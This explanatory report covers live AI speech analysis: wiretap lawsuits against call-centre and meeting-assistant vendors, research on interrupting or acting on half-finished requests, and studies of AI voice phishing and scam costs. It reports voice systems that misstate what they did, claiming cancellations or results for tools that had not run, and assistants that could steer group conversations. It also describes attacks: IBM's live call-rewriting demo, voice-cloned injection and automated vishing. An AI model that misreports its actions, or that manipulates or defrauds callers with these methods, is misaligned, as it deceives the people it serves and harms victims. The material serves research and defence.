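Call centres often analyse calls live to help the person answering. A live system could find the right refund policy while a customer is still explaining the problem. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024) summarises a complaint about one such system, Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, by a man who phoned Verizon. A virtual agent allegedly answered his call, then kept listening after a human took over and supported that person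 in real time. According to the plaintiffs, callers did not know that Google was also listening.

*Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that RingCentral's phone service for dental clinics also worked during calls, producing live transcripts and assessing callers' sentiment without telling them. Another company, Invoca, allegedly turned customers' calls into dashboards, reports and searchable transcripts for its business clients, which suggests that the analysis was mainly used after the call. Businesses can review calls this way for ordinary quality control, such as checking whether staff gave customers correct information.

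SoundHound's software takes restaurant orders by phone and has to understand callers live. In July 2026, a customer who had called a Chipotle restaurant sued SoundHound. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, report that she alleges the software transcribed the call as it happened, took her name and card number, and kept the information to improve SoundHound's models. She had heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but complains that it did not disclose that another company would use the call for its own purposes.

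Meeting assistants can transcribe the speech of people who have never dealt with the supplier. Otter.ai's Notetaker joins online meetings and transcribes them live. According to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*, the man who brought the first suit against the company had no Otter account but had attended a Zoom meeting where the Notetaker was running.

Otter's assistant at least appears in the meeting, but its competitor Granola takes sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers and transcribes it live, so nothing appears on anyone else's screen. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) quotes the company's advertising: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola can notify other participants, for example with a message in the meeting chat, but according to a July 2026 complaint the user has to switch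 these notices on. The complaint also alleges that on some plans Granola trains on anonymised meeting data unless its customer opts out, which the other participants cannot do.

Patients have brought similar claims over "ambient" AI, which records a medical visit and drafts the doctor's notes. Farley and Saladrigas describe suits against Sharp HealthCare and others in which patients allege that they were recorded without their consent and that the software's notes included false statements that they had agreed. The alleged harm does not depend on live analysis, but an invented record of consent would make covert monitoring much harder to prove.

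All these accounts come from complaints, and no court has yet established the facts at trial. The companies' own marketing does confirm part of the Granola complaint, since they advertise the absence of a visible sign.

### Wearable microphones and state interception

Wearable microphones let software like a meeting assistant listen in shops, cars and kitchens. Bee, which Amazon agreed to buy in July 2025, makes a wristband that listens through the day and turns conversations into summaries and reminders. Bee said it processed the audio in real time and did not store it. Not storing audio protects people if someone later steals the company's files, but the software still keeps information from their conversations. The wearer chose to use the device, but a friend or shop assistant may not notice it.

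Listening all day is affordable. AssemblyAI's cheaper live service costs $0.30 for each hour the connection is open, including silence, so sixteen hours would cost $4.80. A device that connected only while somebody was speaking would cost less to run.

States have the access to do this on a much larger scale. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The people on the calls had no notice. Officers could use the archive to retrieve earlier conversations of people who only later attracted their interest, which live analysis alone would not have allowed. Microsoft began a review and in September disabled some of the services the unit was using. The same outlets had reported in March that the unit was training a language model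 on intercepted Arabic conversations so that officers could ask it questions about the people under surveillance.

### Who has to agree to the listening?

Under US law, the legality of monitoring a conversation depends first on consent, and the number of people who must consent varies. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows interception if one party to the conversation agrees. If one of two colleagues on a video call switches on a hidden notetaker, that person's consent is normally enough. Bleicher and Landis explain that the main exception applies when the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. Someone who monitors a call to defraud the other speaker therefore cannot rely on their own consent.

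California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records or eavesdrops on it. Other sections of its Invasion of Privacy Act forbid intercepting communications in transit without authorisation and cover the recording of certain mobile and cordless calls, even if they are not confidential. The Granola complaint argues that breaking California's rules is a separate wrong, so the user's consent cannot protect the company under federal law either.

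Live analysis can carry more legal risk than later analysis. The rule on communications in transit applies to anyone who tries to learn a message's contents while it is being transmitted, even if they don't record it. A company that analyses a call live and deletes the audio could still break this rule. A company that analyses a lawfully obtained recording afterwards may have a better defence on this point.

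Most current lawsuits depend on whether the AI supplier counts as part of the business the caller rang or as an outsider listening in. Some courts treat the supplier as an extension of the business, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own ends. Others treat it as an outsider if it could use the conversation that way, even if it doesn't.

The broader test has helped plaintiffs at an early stage. In the suit over Google's call-centre AI, the judge dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 but let an amended one proceed in February 2025. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that the capability to use the calls may be enough at that stage. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that another judge took the same approach in August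 2025. The court hearing the Invoca case did the same in November.

In the Google case, the plaintiffs have filed a third amended complaint, and Google has asked the judge to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that Google cannot rely on the privacy policies of the companies that use its software to establish consent. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports that Google responded on 10 September that the plaintiffs have made concessions that defeat their claims.

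In August 2026, a US judge refused to dismiss the main claims in the case against Otter.ai. The surviving claims include federal wiretap, California privacy and Illinois biometric claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Otter had argued that it merely provided a service for the meeting's host. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs may still treat the company as an eavesdropper because they plausibly alleged that it used conversations to develop its own products. The judge dismissed a claim about unauthorised computer access. She also found that several plaintiffs had not adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

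Other rulings have favoured the companies. In January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the claim over RingCentral's dental calls, which the plaintiff brought only under federal law. The Wiretap Act exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business, and the judge held that live transcription and analysis were essential to the service RingCentral sold. By that reasoning, a company may be safer selling AI analysis as its core product than collecting the same data for a secondary purpose such as advertising.

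The outcome of a case can depend as much on the equipment used as on secrecy. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled for the pizza chain Papa John's and its call-centre contractor under the section on mobile and cordless calls. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for lawyers who defend such cases, explains that the contractor's staff used internet-connected computers, which are not among the telephones the section lists. The customer suing SoundHound relies partly on the same section, but her case is in a state court, which the federal ruling does not bind.

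Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) predicted that this requirement would weaken cases based only on what a supplier could do with the data, citing *Popa*, which held that routine website tracking caused no such injury if it collected nothing embarrassing or otherwise private. In July 2026, a judge dismissed a complaint about Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Google's AI had actually used. The plaintiffs have since amended the complaint. But the judges in the Otter and RingCentral cases accepted secret listening as an injury, so people who can show that a system analysed their own conversation have a better chance.

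Someone has to discover the monitoring before any of these laws can help. The plaintiffs in the Granola and SoundHound cases could quote an advertisement and a privacy policy, but a private person running an open-weight model on a laptop publishes no such documents.

### Emotion recognition at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, whether or not those people consent. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice.

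Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work prohibits call centres from using voice analysis to track whether their staff are angry. The ban doesn't cover tracking anger or impatience in customers, but the Act requires call centres to inform people exposed to emotion recognition.

The guidelines also exclude written text from the definition, because text alone is not biometric data. A system that labels an employee "anxious" because their voice trembles would break the ban, but a language model that applies the same label because the transcript contains "I can't cope with this" probably would not. Data protection law would still apply. Many systems that reason over partial speech work from a transcript, so much of what they infer about an employee's mood would fall outside the ban.

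## Can it interrupt people or act on words they have not finished?

Yes, although the systems researchers have tested make many mistakes when they do it. Unlike covert monitoring, pre-emption changes the conversation. A system can speak over someone, act on a guess about what they want, or change or block their words before the listener hears them. The first two depend on partial speech, but altering words does not. IBM demonstrated this on a live call in 2024 with a program that worked one sentence at a time.

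### Speaking over someone

Chiang and colleagues tested whether SHANKS, their system that reasons about speech in chunks, could interrupt people who were making a mistake. They produced 2,420 recordings, averaging about 49 seconds, in which a synthetic voice describes a primary-school maths problem and then solves it aloud. Two language models, one much weaker than the other, wrote the solutions, and GPT-4o reworded them to sound like speech. The system was supposed to interrupt only the 1,140 wrong solutions and let the other 1,280 finish.

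It interrupted 84.8% of the speakers whose solution was wrong and 30.6% of those whose solution was right. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 63.9% of the interruptions of speakers with wrong solutions as valid, meaning that they correctly pointed out a mistake or something unclear. On average they came about five seconds after the first error. The table compares this version with several others.

| Version | Interrupted when wrong | Interrupted when right | Valid interruptions in the wrong group | Average delay after the first error |
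|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning before the decision | 13.8% | 1.4% | 26.8% | 6.5 seconds |
| SHANKS, three-second chunks | 88.7% | 41.1% | 60.3% | 1.6 seconds |
| SHANKS, four-second chunks | 84.8% | 30.6% | 63.9% | 5.1 seconds |
| SHANKS, five-second chunks | 83.1% | 26.9% | 66.2% | 8.2 seconds |
| Transcript and a stronger text model | 86.1% | 24.9% | 78.3% | 6.9 seconds |

Reasoning clearly helps, and a better reasoner helps more. But the four-second version still interrupted about 1,360 speakers, and the judge rejected about 640 of those interruptions, or 47%. It accepted about a quarter of the interruptions in the correct group, because a solution can reach the right answer through an odd or ambiguous step. The judge, GPT-4o, had also written the reasoning the team used to train the model, so it may have been lenient.

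With three-second chunks, the system interrupted about three and a half seconds sooner, but it also interrupted ten more of every hundred speakers who were right.

Chiang and colleagues "do not advocate that it is good to have a model that interrupts". They note that some people may find it annoying, and leave users and deployers to decide when to let the model interrupt, if at all. That is reasonable for a tutor, but in other cases the deployer, rather than the user, may benefit from the interruption. For example, a debt collector's system could cut in each time a customer began to dispute a charge.

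The experiment does not show how an interruption affects what the speaker says next, because the speakers were synthetic and the system received no more of their speech once it had interrupted. In the bank call, a customer who has said only "I'm down in Miami this week and my card…" might hear "No problem, let's confirm it's you". They might then answer several identity questions before mentioning that the card is missing, or assume that the bank already knows.

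Systems also talk over people by accident. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) played 100 recordings of real people, with hesitations and false starts, to six voice systems. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime started speaking before the user had finished in 13.5% of its replies, and Ultravox, an open-weight model, did so in 47.9%. Ultravox opened 88% of its replies with a filler such as "Let me check on that", often while the user was still talking. *τ-Voice* (2026) cites an earlier study, *Talking Turns*, which also found that models interrupt at the wrong moments.

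### Learning when to speak

A model can learn when to speak. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of training examples for AI assistants in group conversations. OpenAI's models wrote 16,000 conversations, each between an assistant and two to six people, and the team divided them into about 217,000 decisions. At each one, the model reads up to eight recent messages and either speaks or stays silent. In 86% of the cases where the assistant should speak, nobody has addressed it, so it has to judge from the conversation whether it is needed.

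The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, at each stage of training.

| Stage | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.1% | 12.8% |
| After training on the examples | 4.4% | 52.1% |
| After further training with rewards | 22.7% | 18.6% |

Before training, the model talked far too much. Training on the examples made it talk less, but then it missed half of its chances to contribute. In the last stage, the team scored each decision and subtracted an extra penalty for needless interruptions. The developer sets the size of that penalty and could reward other behaviour instead, such as steering a group towards a product.

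A small model can learn good timing. After training on the examples, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.740 on the paper's main measure, close to the 0.747 scored by a model nearly nine times its size. The data and code are public.

Nama and colleagues warn that models that are better at judging when to speak could be used to "strategically influence conversations", amplify persuasive messages or slip misinformation into a group. In a committee meeting, for example, an assistant might stay quiet while one side makes its case and offer a helpful-sounding statistic whenever the other side hesitates. The pattern would be hard to notice because each remark could be true and polite.

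The team did not test whether well-timed remarks change anyone's mind. It used synthetic text conversations, and the model could choose to speak only between turns, so it did not learn to interrupt someone mid-sentence. Nama and colleagues recommend precautions such as monitoring when the assistant intervenes and adjusting how readily it does so, but these would work only if the operator wanted them to.

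### Acting on half a request

An AI system can silently call a tool before a person finishes speaking, whereas people notice when it talks over them. Chiang and colleagues tested such early calls with 500 spoken travel requests, which lasted 19 seconds on average and needed about five calls each to services such as flight and hotel searches. If a user asks for the cheapest flight from Hangzhou to Seoul on a certain date and then for a rental car near the airport, the system can search for the flight before the user mentions the car.

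| Method | Required calls that succeeded before the speaker finished | Required calls that succeeded in total | Requests completed | Tokens written between the end of the speech and the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the whole request | 0% | 86.5% | 63.2% | 313 |
| Call tools early (SHANKS) | 56.9% | 71.3% | 35.2% | 54 |
| Call tools early, then finish the job after the endpoint | 57.3% | 90.0% | 62.3% | 117 |

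A request counted as complete only if every call succeeded, and SHANKS rarely retried failed calls. To address this, the combined method kept the successful early calls and passed everything else to the model that waits for the speaker to finish. It completed almost as many requests as waiting did, with much less left to do after the speaker stopped.

This result provides little evidence about actions that are hard to undo. In the experiment, GPT-4o compared each call with a list of the correct ones, and the system received an error message if there was no match, so it could discard its wrong early guesses. A real airline's website would not return an error if the system searched for flights to the wrong city, and it would let the system buy a ticket there.

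Commercial voice systems already call tools before the user has finished speaking. In Lin and colleagues' test, xAI's Grok made its first call early in 41.6% of cases, and GPT-Realtime did in 10.8%. One user asked for flights to Rome on 1 June, then changed this to Milan on 3 June. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 called the search tool more than two seconds before the user stopped talking and searched for Rome. Only GPT-Realtime handled the whole request correctly.

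Speed did help when another user made three clear requests without changing any of them. Gemini Live 3.1 finished in 3.9 seconds, compared with 9.2 for GPT-Realtime.

Gemini Live 3.1 produced no speech in 22 of the 100 tests, but it still used tools in 86% of those 22. A user might think the system had not heard a request when it had acted on it. The tools in the test were harmless imitations, but the actions they imitated included booking a ticket, cancelling a pending action and changing the account that pays a bill.

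*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between producing a tool call, sending it and finding out what happened afterwards. Only sending the call affects anyone else, so a system could prepare a refund while the customer is still explaining the problem, then hold it until the customer has finished and agreed. The survey describes a commercial product, Yuma Voice AI, that obtains spoken confirmation before carrying out operations such as cancellations and refunds.

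Even a search can be impossible to take back completely. If someone says "Find me a divorce lawyer near… no, forget it", the system may have searched before they finished, revealing to another company what they were considering. The system can discard the results, but it cannot delete the other company's record of the search.

### Requests that people take back

Speakers often correct themselves, and voice systems handle this badly. In Lin and colleagues' test, GPT-Realtime did best on the recordings in which users changed a detail mid-sentence, completing 58.8% of the tasks. A traditional chain of three models did worst, completing 17.6%. Its transcription program could finalize the original wording before the correction arrived, and in that case the language model never received the new version.

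Users may also withdraw a request after they finish speaking, while the system is working on it. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five recent commercial systems. In one set of 20 conversations, a simulated user made five requests at once and then dropped one while the tools were still running. GPT-Live left the unwanted result out of its report in only 40% of these conversations, compared with 85–95% for the other four systems.

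He and colleagues scored what the systems said, not whether they stopped the work. A system that leaves a cancelled booking out of its reply may still have made the booking. After users changed their requests, Grok and Gemini also sometimes announced results for tools that had not finished running. A system's spoken assurance that it has cancelled or completed something is therefore weak evidence that it has done so.

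Interrupting the system may not help much either. Modi, Mahajan and colleagues at the data company Labelbox studied what happens when a user interrupts with new information (*EchoChain*, 2026). Some systems acknowledged the change and then ignored it, for example by recommending a caffeinated drink to a user who had just ruled out caffeine. Others dropped a requirement they had been following, or answered the interruption and abandoned the original task.

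None of the four systems passed more than half of the 200 conversations. Grok did best with 48.5%, and Gemini Live 2.5 did worst with 16.5%. Everyday results would probably be better, because the team kept only conversations in which at least one system had seemed to fail. The team also ran 48 conversations without an interruption. The four systems failed 55 times in total in those runs, compared with 92 times when the user interrupted the same conversations, so much of the difficulty came from having to revise an answer already under way.

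The bank customer whose card is missing could face both problems. If the system starts to approve the payment at the word "Miami", the customer has to notice and object, and the objection has to reach the part of the system handling the payment.

### When the voice contradicts the words

A system can misjudge what someone wants even after hearing a complete sentence, because people also express their wishes through tone. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) gave four commercial voice systems three jobs in which the caller's words and voice pointed to opposite decisions. They ran each situation five times with each system.

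| Situation | How the caller sounded | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency dispatcher calls back someone who says everything is fine | Crying | Ended the call as routine in 20 of 20 runs |
| A bank checks an $8,400 transfer that the customer says is genuine | Frightened | Approved it in 19 of 20 runs |
| A charity asks for volunteers, and the person says yes | Sarcastic | Signed the person up in 20 of 20 runs |

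Three of the four systems could usually identify the crying, fear or sarcasm when the researchers asked about it directly, but they did not use this information in their decisions. When told not to rely on words alone if the customer sounded pressured, they escalated the frightened customer's transfer in 15 of 20 runs. A similar instruction to the dispatcher changed the outcome in only 1 of 20 runs.

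The voices were synthetic and there were few situations, but a larger test found the same tendency. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 systems on 183 scenarios in which the sound of a call changes the right action. When the sound was a reason for caution, the systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time, while they were overcautious on only 12% of the ordinary calls. In one scenario, a customer agrees to have a utility cut off while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The four leading systems all identified the monitor, yet three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold the rules require.

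Neither test involved unfinished speech, so early reasoning did not cause these mistakes. It could make them worse, because a system that acts sooner has heard less of the speaker's voice. For example, a customer whose abuser is standing beside them may say the expected words at first and begin to falter only near the end.

The failures also make some kinds of misuse easier. A person who coerces a victim into authorising a payment may need to control only what the victim says, because the system is likely to ignore the fear in the victim's voice.

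### Changing or blocking words on their way to the listener

A program that sits between two speakers can change what one says before the other hears it, and neither may notice. Lee's *Audio-jacking* describes IBM's demonstration of such a program. It transcribed a live call, and a language model checked each sentence for a bank account number. When the model found one, the program replaced the number and played the new sentence in a copy of the speaker's voice. It passed on all other sentences unchanged. According to Security Boulevard's *IBM Shows How Generative AI Tools Can Hijack Live Calls* (2024), the language model could also have altered other kinds of information.

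The two speakers in IBM's test did not realise that anyone had altered their call. But the test was a prepared demonstration in which the program replaced only one kind of detail, and an attacker would first need access to the call, for instance through a compromised phone or internet calling service. The program also took a few seconds to make each change, so it covered the delay with phrases such as "give me one second to look it up". Lee expected more complicated conversations to be harder to manipulate.

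The program processed whole sentences rather than partial speech. A faster system might need fewer excuses for its delays. Live translation already requires a machine to start speaking before the original sentence ends, and listeners expect the words and voice to differ from the speaker's. A rigged translation system could therefore change an amount or leave out a condition more easily than a program that has to imitate an ordinary call. Someone who understands both languages might notice, but would not normally need the translation.

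Lee advises people who become suspicious to repeat and paraphrase sensitive details. This may expose a crude substitution, but it may not work on the same line. Lee also reports that the language model could recognize a request such as "Could you repeat it?" and change the answer too.

*Injected and Leaked* (2026) extends the idea to an internet-connected desk phone in a private office. The researchers picked up a caller's voice from the phone, waited for words such as "quote" or "confirmation", and then played an invented reply in a copy of that voice to the person using the phone. Their system stops listening while it speaks, so this attack does not need full duplex either.

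In some virtual worlds, a host can control who hears whom without any AI. In *Omniscience for the Masses*, Mengascini, Aurelio and colleagues (2026) studied platforms where ordinary users build spaces for others to visit. They found that the creator of a space could secretly monitor private conversations and manipulate what visitors see and hear. VRChat lets creators adjust the range and volume of a voice, so they can make one person hard to hear. Roblox lets them send a visitor's microphone audio to any speaker in the space. These are normal building tools, so an attacker would not need to find a software flaw.

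Blocking speech is simpler than rewriting it because the program does not have to produce anything convincing. Operators are also most tempted to act on partial speech when blocking, since a block works only if it comes before the listener hears the words. A prison phone system that cut the line at "Make sure she doesn't…" might interrupt a father saying "Make sure she doesn't miss the bus", or it might stop a threat against a witness.

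### When an interruption helps

Some interruptions are welcome. A student who gets a number wrong early in a calculation may spend the next half-minute building on it, and an immediate correction saves that effort. Chiang and colleagues had this use in mind for SHANKS.

In emergencies, politeness matters much less. A human dispatcher may cut off a caller's explanation to get an address, because an ambulance can set off while the caller explains the rest. In one of Mangla's scenarios, a ship's radio operator asks for a routine radio check while a faint mayday is audible underneath. The correct response is to acknowledge the mayday and order silence on the channel, even if the first speaker has not finished. In another, a caller reports a strong smell of gas, and the line drops as they give the address. The system should try to call back rather than send a crew to an address it has only half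 heard.

Mangla's results give some reason for optimism about obvious emergencies. When the four leading systems recognised acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, they followed the words alone in only 6% of cases, compared with 52% when they recognised quieter states, such as confusion or resignation. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a system might step in for a caller who is screaming but not for one who sounds resigned.

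Stopping a payment can also help. US guidance on fraud against older people treats a second voice coaching the caller as a warning sign. A bank's system that detected one could pause the transfer before the customer finished authorising it. A mistaken pause would delay the customer by a few minutes, whereas a transfer made too soon might cost them their savings, so early action is easier to justify when it delays something than when it completes it.

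The same reasoning favors waiting in teaching, where a correction that comes a few seconds late does little harm. SHANKS interrupted almost a third of the speakers who were right, and a student who is often stopped for no reason may begin to doubt correct work. A tutor could instead mark a possible mistake on the screen and let the student decide whether to finish the sentence.

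## Does it make live phone scams cheaper or more effective?

Criminals save the most money by replacing human callers with software, which is already possible. Having the software reason while the victim is still speaking makes each call slightly more expensive. Criminals might still want this if it fooled more people, but the main experiments do not separate its effect from that of realistic voices, fluent scripts and cheap calling.

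### Why phone fraud needed people

An email scammer can send one message to a million people for almost nothing. Voice phishing has traditionally needed human operators, as Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. An operator working an eight-hour shift has time for at most 48 ten-minute conversations, and far fewer if most people don't pick up. The operator must also speak the victim's language, keep a false story straight and answer questions the script doesn't cover. A recorded message saves on wages, but it can't answer questions such as "Which branch are you calling from?"

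By 2024, language models could answer such questions, but their timing tended to reveal that they were machines. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested ViKing, a turn-based AI system for voice phishing ("vishing"), in live phone conversations with 240 volunteers. In a quarter of the calls, ViKing's average delay was more than 2.1 seconds, over ten times the typical gap between people.

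Replying sooner would have made another problem worse. ViKing already treated some pauses as the end of a turn and talked over people, and one volunteer said this was how they knew it was AI. Another noticed that it could not wait quietly while they looked something up. When people spelled out a password or read a long number in bursts, it also took the first burst for the whole answer. That happened in 45 of the 720 calls, and ViKing's attempts to obtain a password failed more often in those calls.

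Full-duplex systems are better at waiting while a person pauses. According to OpenAI, the language-teaching company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 cut interruptions of its learners by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems. The ability that helps a tutor wait for a hesitant student could also help a fraudulent caller wait while someone looks for a bank card.

### The first live tests

Each of ViKing's volunteers played a secretary at an invented company and had a list of facts about it, some confidential. Each volunteer received three calls. Two were harmless, and in the third the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number.

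Of the 240 volunteers, 124 (52%) gave ViKing the information it asked for. Warnings greatly reduced that rate, from 77% among volunteers who were only asked to act professionally to 33% among those told that the company had already suffered phone scams and that they were responsible for protecting its information.

Figueiredo and colleagues told the volunteers afterwards that the callers were machines, and 82% said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Even if everyone who was fooled disclosed information, at least 81 of the 124 successes came from people who said they had known. Hindsight may have inflated the 82%, and a secretary might expect some legitimate callers to be automated. Still, the result suggests that a scam can work without a convincing imitation of a person. However, volunteers who rated the voice as more realistic were modestly more likely to have disclosed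 something.

The scam calls lasted less than two minutes on average and cost about $0.39 each. Including the cost of failed calls, each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much warning the volunteers had received. No human callers made the same calls, so the experiment cannot show whether ViKing did better or worse than a person. The volunteers also had none of their own money or secrets at stake.

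*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, by Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), tested whether an AI caller could carry out the online steps of a scam, such as moving money out of a bank account, while it was still on the phone. The AI caller succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts (36%), with success rates from 20% to 60% across the five scams. A success cost less than $0.75 on average, although the one successful bank transfer cost $2.51 and took about three minutes.

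The researchers played the victim themselves and believed whatever the caller told them, so the test provides no evidence about persuasion. Many failures happened because the system misheard something, such as a username or password.

### What 4,100 people made of AI callers

The much larger study by Heiding and colleagues, four of whom work at Meta, appeared in July 2026. It combined a survey of 4,100 US adults with 12 interviews. The team created calls for five scams: a problem with a MasterCard account, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a story involving the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress. The AI voices came from Meta's Llama Full Duplex, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode and the voice companies Sesame, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. The team compared them with human recordings.

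Each survey participant listened to one recording or read one transcript instead of taking a live call, then rated the caller and said whether they would do as the caller asked. A live call might deceive more people because it gives them no time to reflect, or fewer because they could ask the caller a question and hear it answer badly.

Across all five scams, 16.5% of participants said that they would comply or were unsure. The story mattered a great deal, as the odds of compliance show. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

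| Scam | Odds of compliance, compared with the MasterCard scam |
|---|---|
| Gmail account | No significant difference |
| Donation | About 3 times as high |
| Police and grandmother | 3.1 times as high |
| Sister in distress, in a cloned voice | 5.33 times as high |

The sister scam, which used a voice cloned with ElevenLabs, had the highest compliance rate at 36.1%. The rate for the MasterCard scam was roughly 10%, calculated from the odds. Scams with human voices also had high compliance rates when the story was good, reaching 32.6% for the donation request and 24.1% for the grandmother scam.

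Heiding and colleagues found that listeners rated the best AI voices, especially Sesame's, about as highly as human voices, and occasionally slightly higher. In ordinary, non-scam conversations, listeners rated Sesame as more human-like than Llama Full Duplex, Gemini or OpenAI's voice. Survey participants heard recordings, which could not interrupt them or wait for them, so Llama Full Duplex had little chance to benefit from being full-duplex.

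The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller, whether or not they thought it was human. In the interviews, several people said that something in the AI voices made them suspicious, while the same words seemed less artificial in writing, so a synthetic voice can work against a scammer. The researchers conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion, which they do not rule out in future systems.

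### Can people hear the difference?

Participants in the survey correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, but human voices only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. Someone who answered "AI" for seven out of every ten recordings without listening would have done about as well. People who never used AI scored about three percentage points higher than frequent users.

Listeners did even worse in a smaller experiment. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 listeners 16 openings of scam calls, half of them AI and half human recordings of the same scripts. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the scripts contained the same "um"s and "uh"s for both kinds of speaker.

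Listeners also struggle to detect copies of a particular person's voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington (2024) reports that listeners mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time.

All of these listeners heard recordings, so they did not experience delayed replies or clumsy interruptions themselves. On a live call, bad timing is an extra clue that a voice is synthetic. A full-duplex system would weaken that clue, leaving people to judge by the sound of the voice, which they do badly.

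### A week of trust-building by text

The strongest evidence that an AI can outdo a human scammer comes from research on romance-baiting scams and involves no phone calls. In these scams, criminals befriend or court someone over weeks of messages, then steer the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficking victims, and a week-long simulation with 22 volunteers.

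Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one AI, and believed both were human. At the end of the week, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also sent the AI most of their messages and reported trusting it more, with one describing it as "a very good listener".

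The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and experienced criminals might have done better. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps and gave different reasons, which could account for some of the gap. Gross reports in *AI Outperforms Humans at Building Trust for Online Scams* that Anthropic, whose Claude model handled the AI's side of the conversations, said the study used an older version and that newer ones undergo more testing to reduce deceptive behaviour.

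The conversations took place entirely in text, so an attentive, tireless correspondent was enough to produce the result without a realistic voice or split-second timing.

The interviews suggest that faster reasoning could matter more in the final stage of a scam, when the victim pays. According to Gressel and colleagues, 87% of the labour goes into making contact and building trust, which criminals have begun to automate. They give the final stage to senior staff, who must improvise, read emotions and respond to resistance as it arises. The insiders considered this stage too important to leave to software.

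### The price of a ten-minute call

Heiding and colleagues estimated a scammer's expected hourly earnings with each kind of caller. They put the cost of developing an AI caller at about $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. The table's hourly profits for individual AI voices are calculated from the number of days of nonstop calling needed to recover that sum.

| Caller | Expected result per hour | Days needed to recover the development cost |
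|---|---|---|
| Human at US wages | Loss of $27 | Not applicable |
| Llama Full Duplex, OpenAI or Play.AI | Loss | Never |
| Sesame | Profit of about $1.00 | 655 |
| Gemini | Profit of about $2.40 | 282 |
| ElevenLabs | Profit of about $3.00 | 226 |

These margins are thin for a single phone line, but software, unlike a human operator, can make many calls at once. With a hundred lines, the 226 days for ElevenLabs would fall to just over two if enough people answered.

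Comparing the cost of AI with US wages makes AI look more competitive than it is, since many scam call centres operate where labour is much cheaper. Fred Heiding has acknowledged online that a worker in the Philippines on about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, but he expects this to change in the coming years. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers also cost less than AI.

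For a more current comparison, GPT-Live-1's voice layer costs five cents a minute, or $0.50 for a ten-minute call. The cost of the reasoning model depends on how often it runs and how much it reads and writes.

The estimates below assume that the victim takes 40 turns. Each time the model reasons, it reads 2,200 tokens, enough for its instructions and an average-length transcript of the call so far, and writes 320 tokens. The per-token prices for GPT-5.4 mini and the stronger GPT-5.5 are the same as in the earlier monitoring estimates. The turn-based rows show the cost of reasoning once after each of the victim's turns. The other rows show the cost of reasoning every four seconds, as SHANKS does, for a total of 150 times.

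| Caller | Voice layer | Reasoning or wages | Total for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, after each turn | $0.50 | $0.12 | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, every four seconds | $0.50 | $0.46 | $0.96 |
| GPT-5.5, after each turn | $0.50 | $0.82 | $1.32 |
| GPT-5.5, every four seconds | $0.50 | $3.09 | $3.59 |
| Human at the US federal minimum wage | None | $1.21 | $1.21 |
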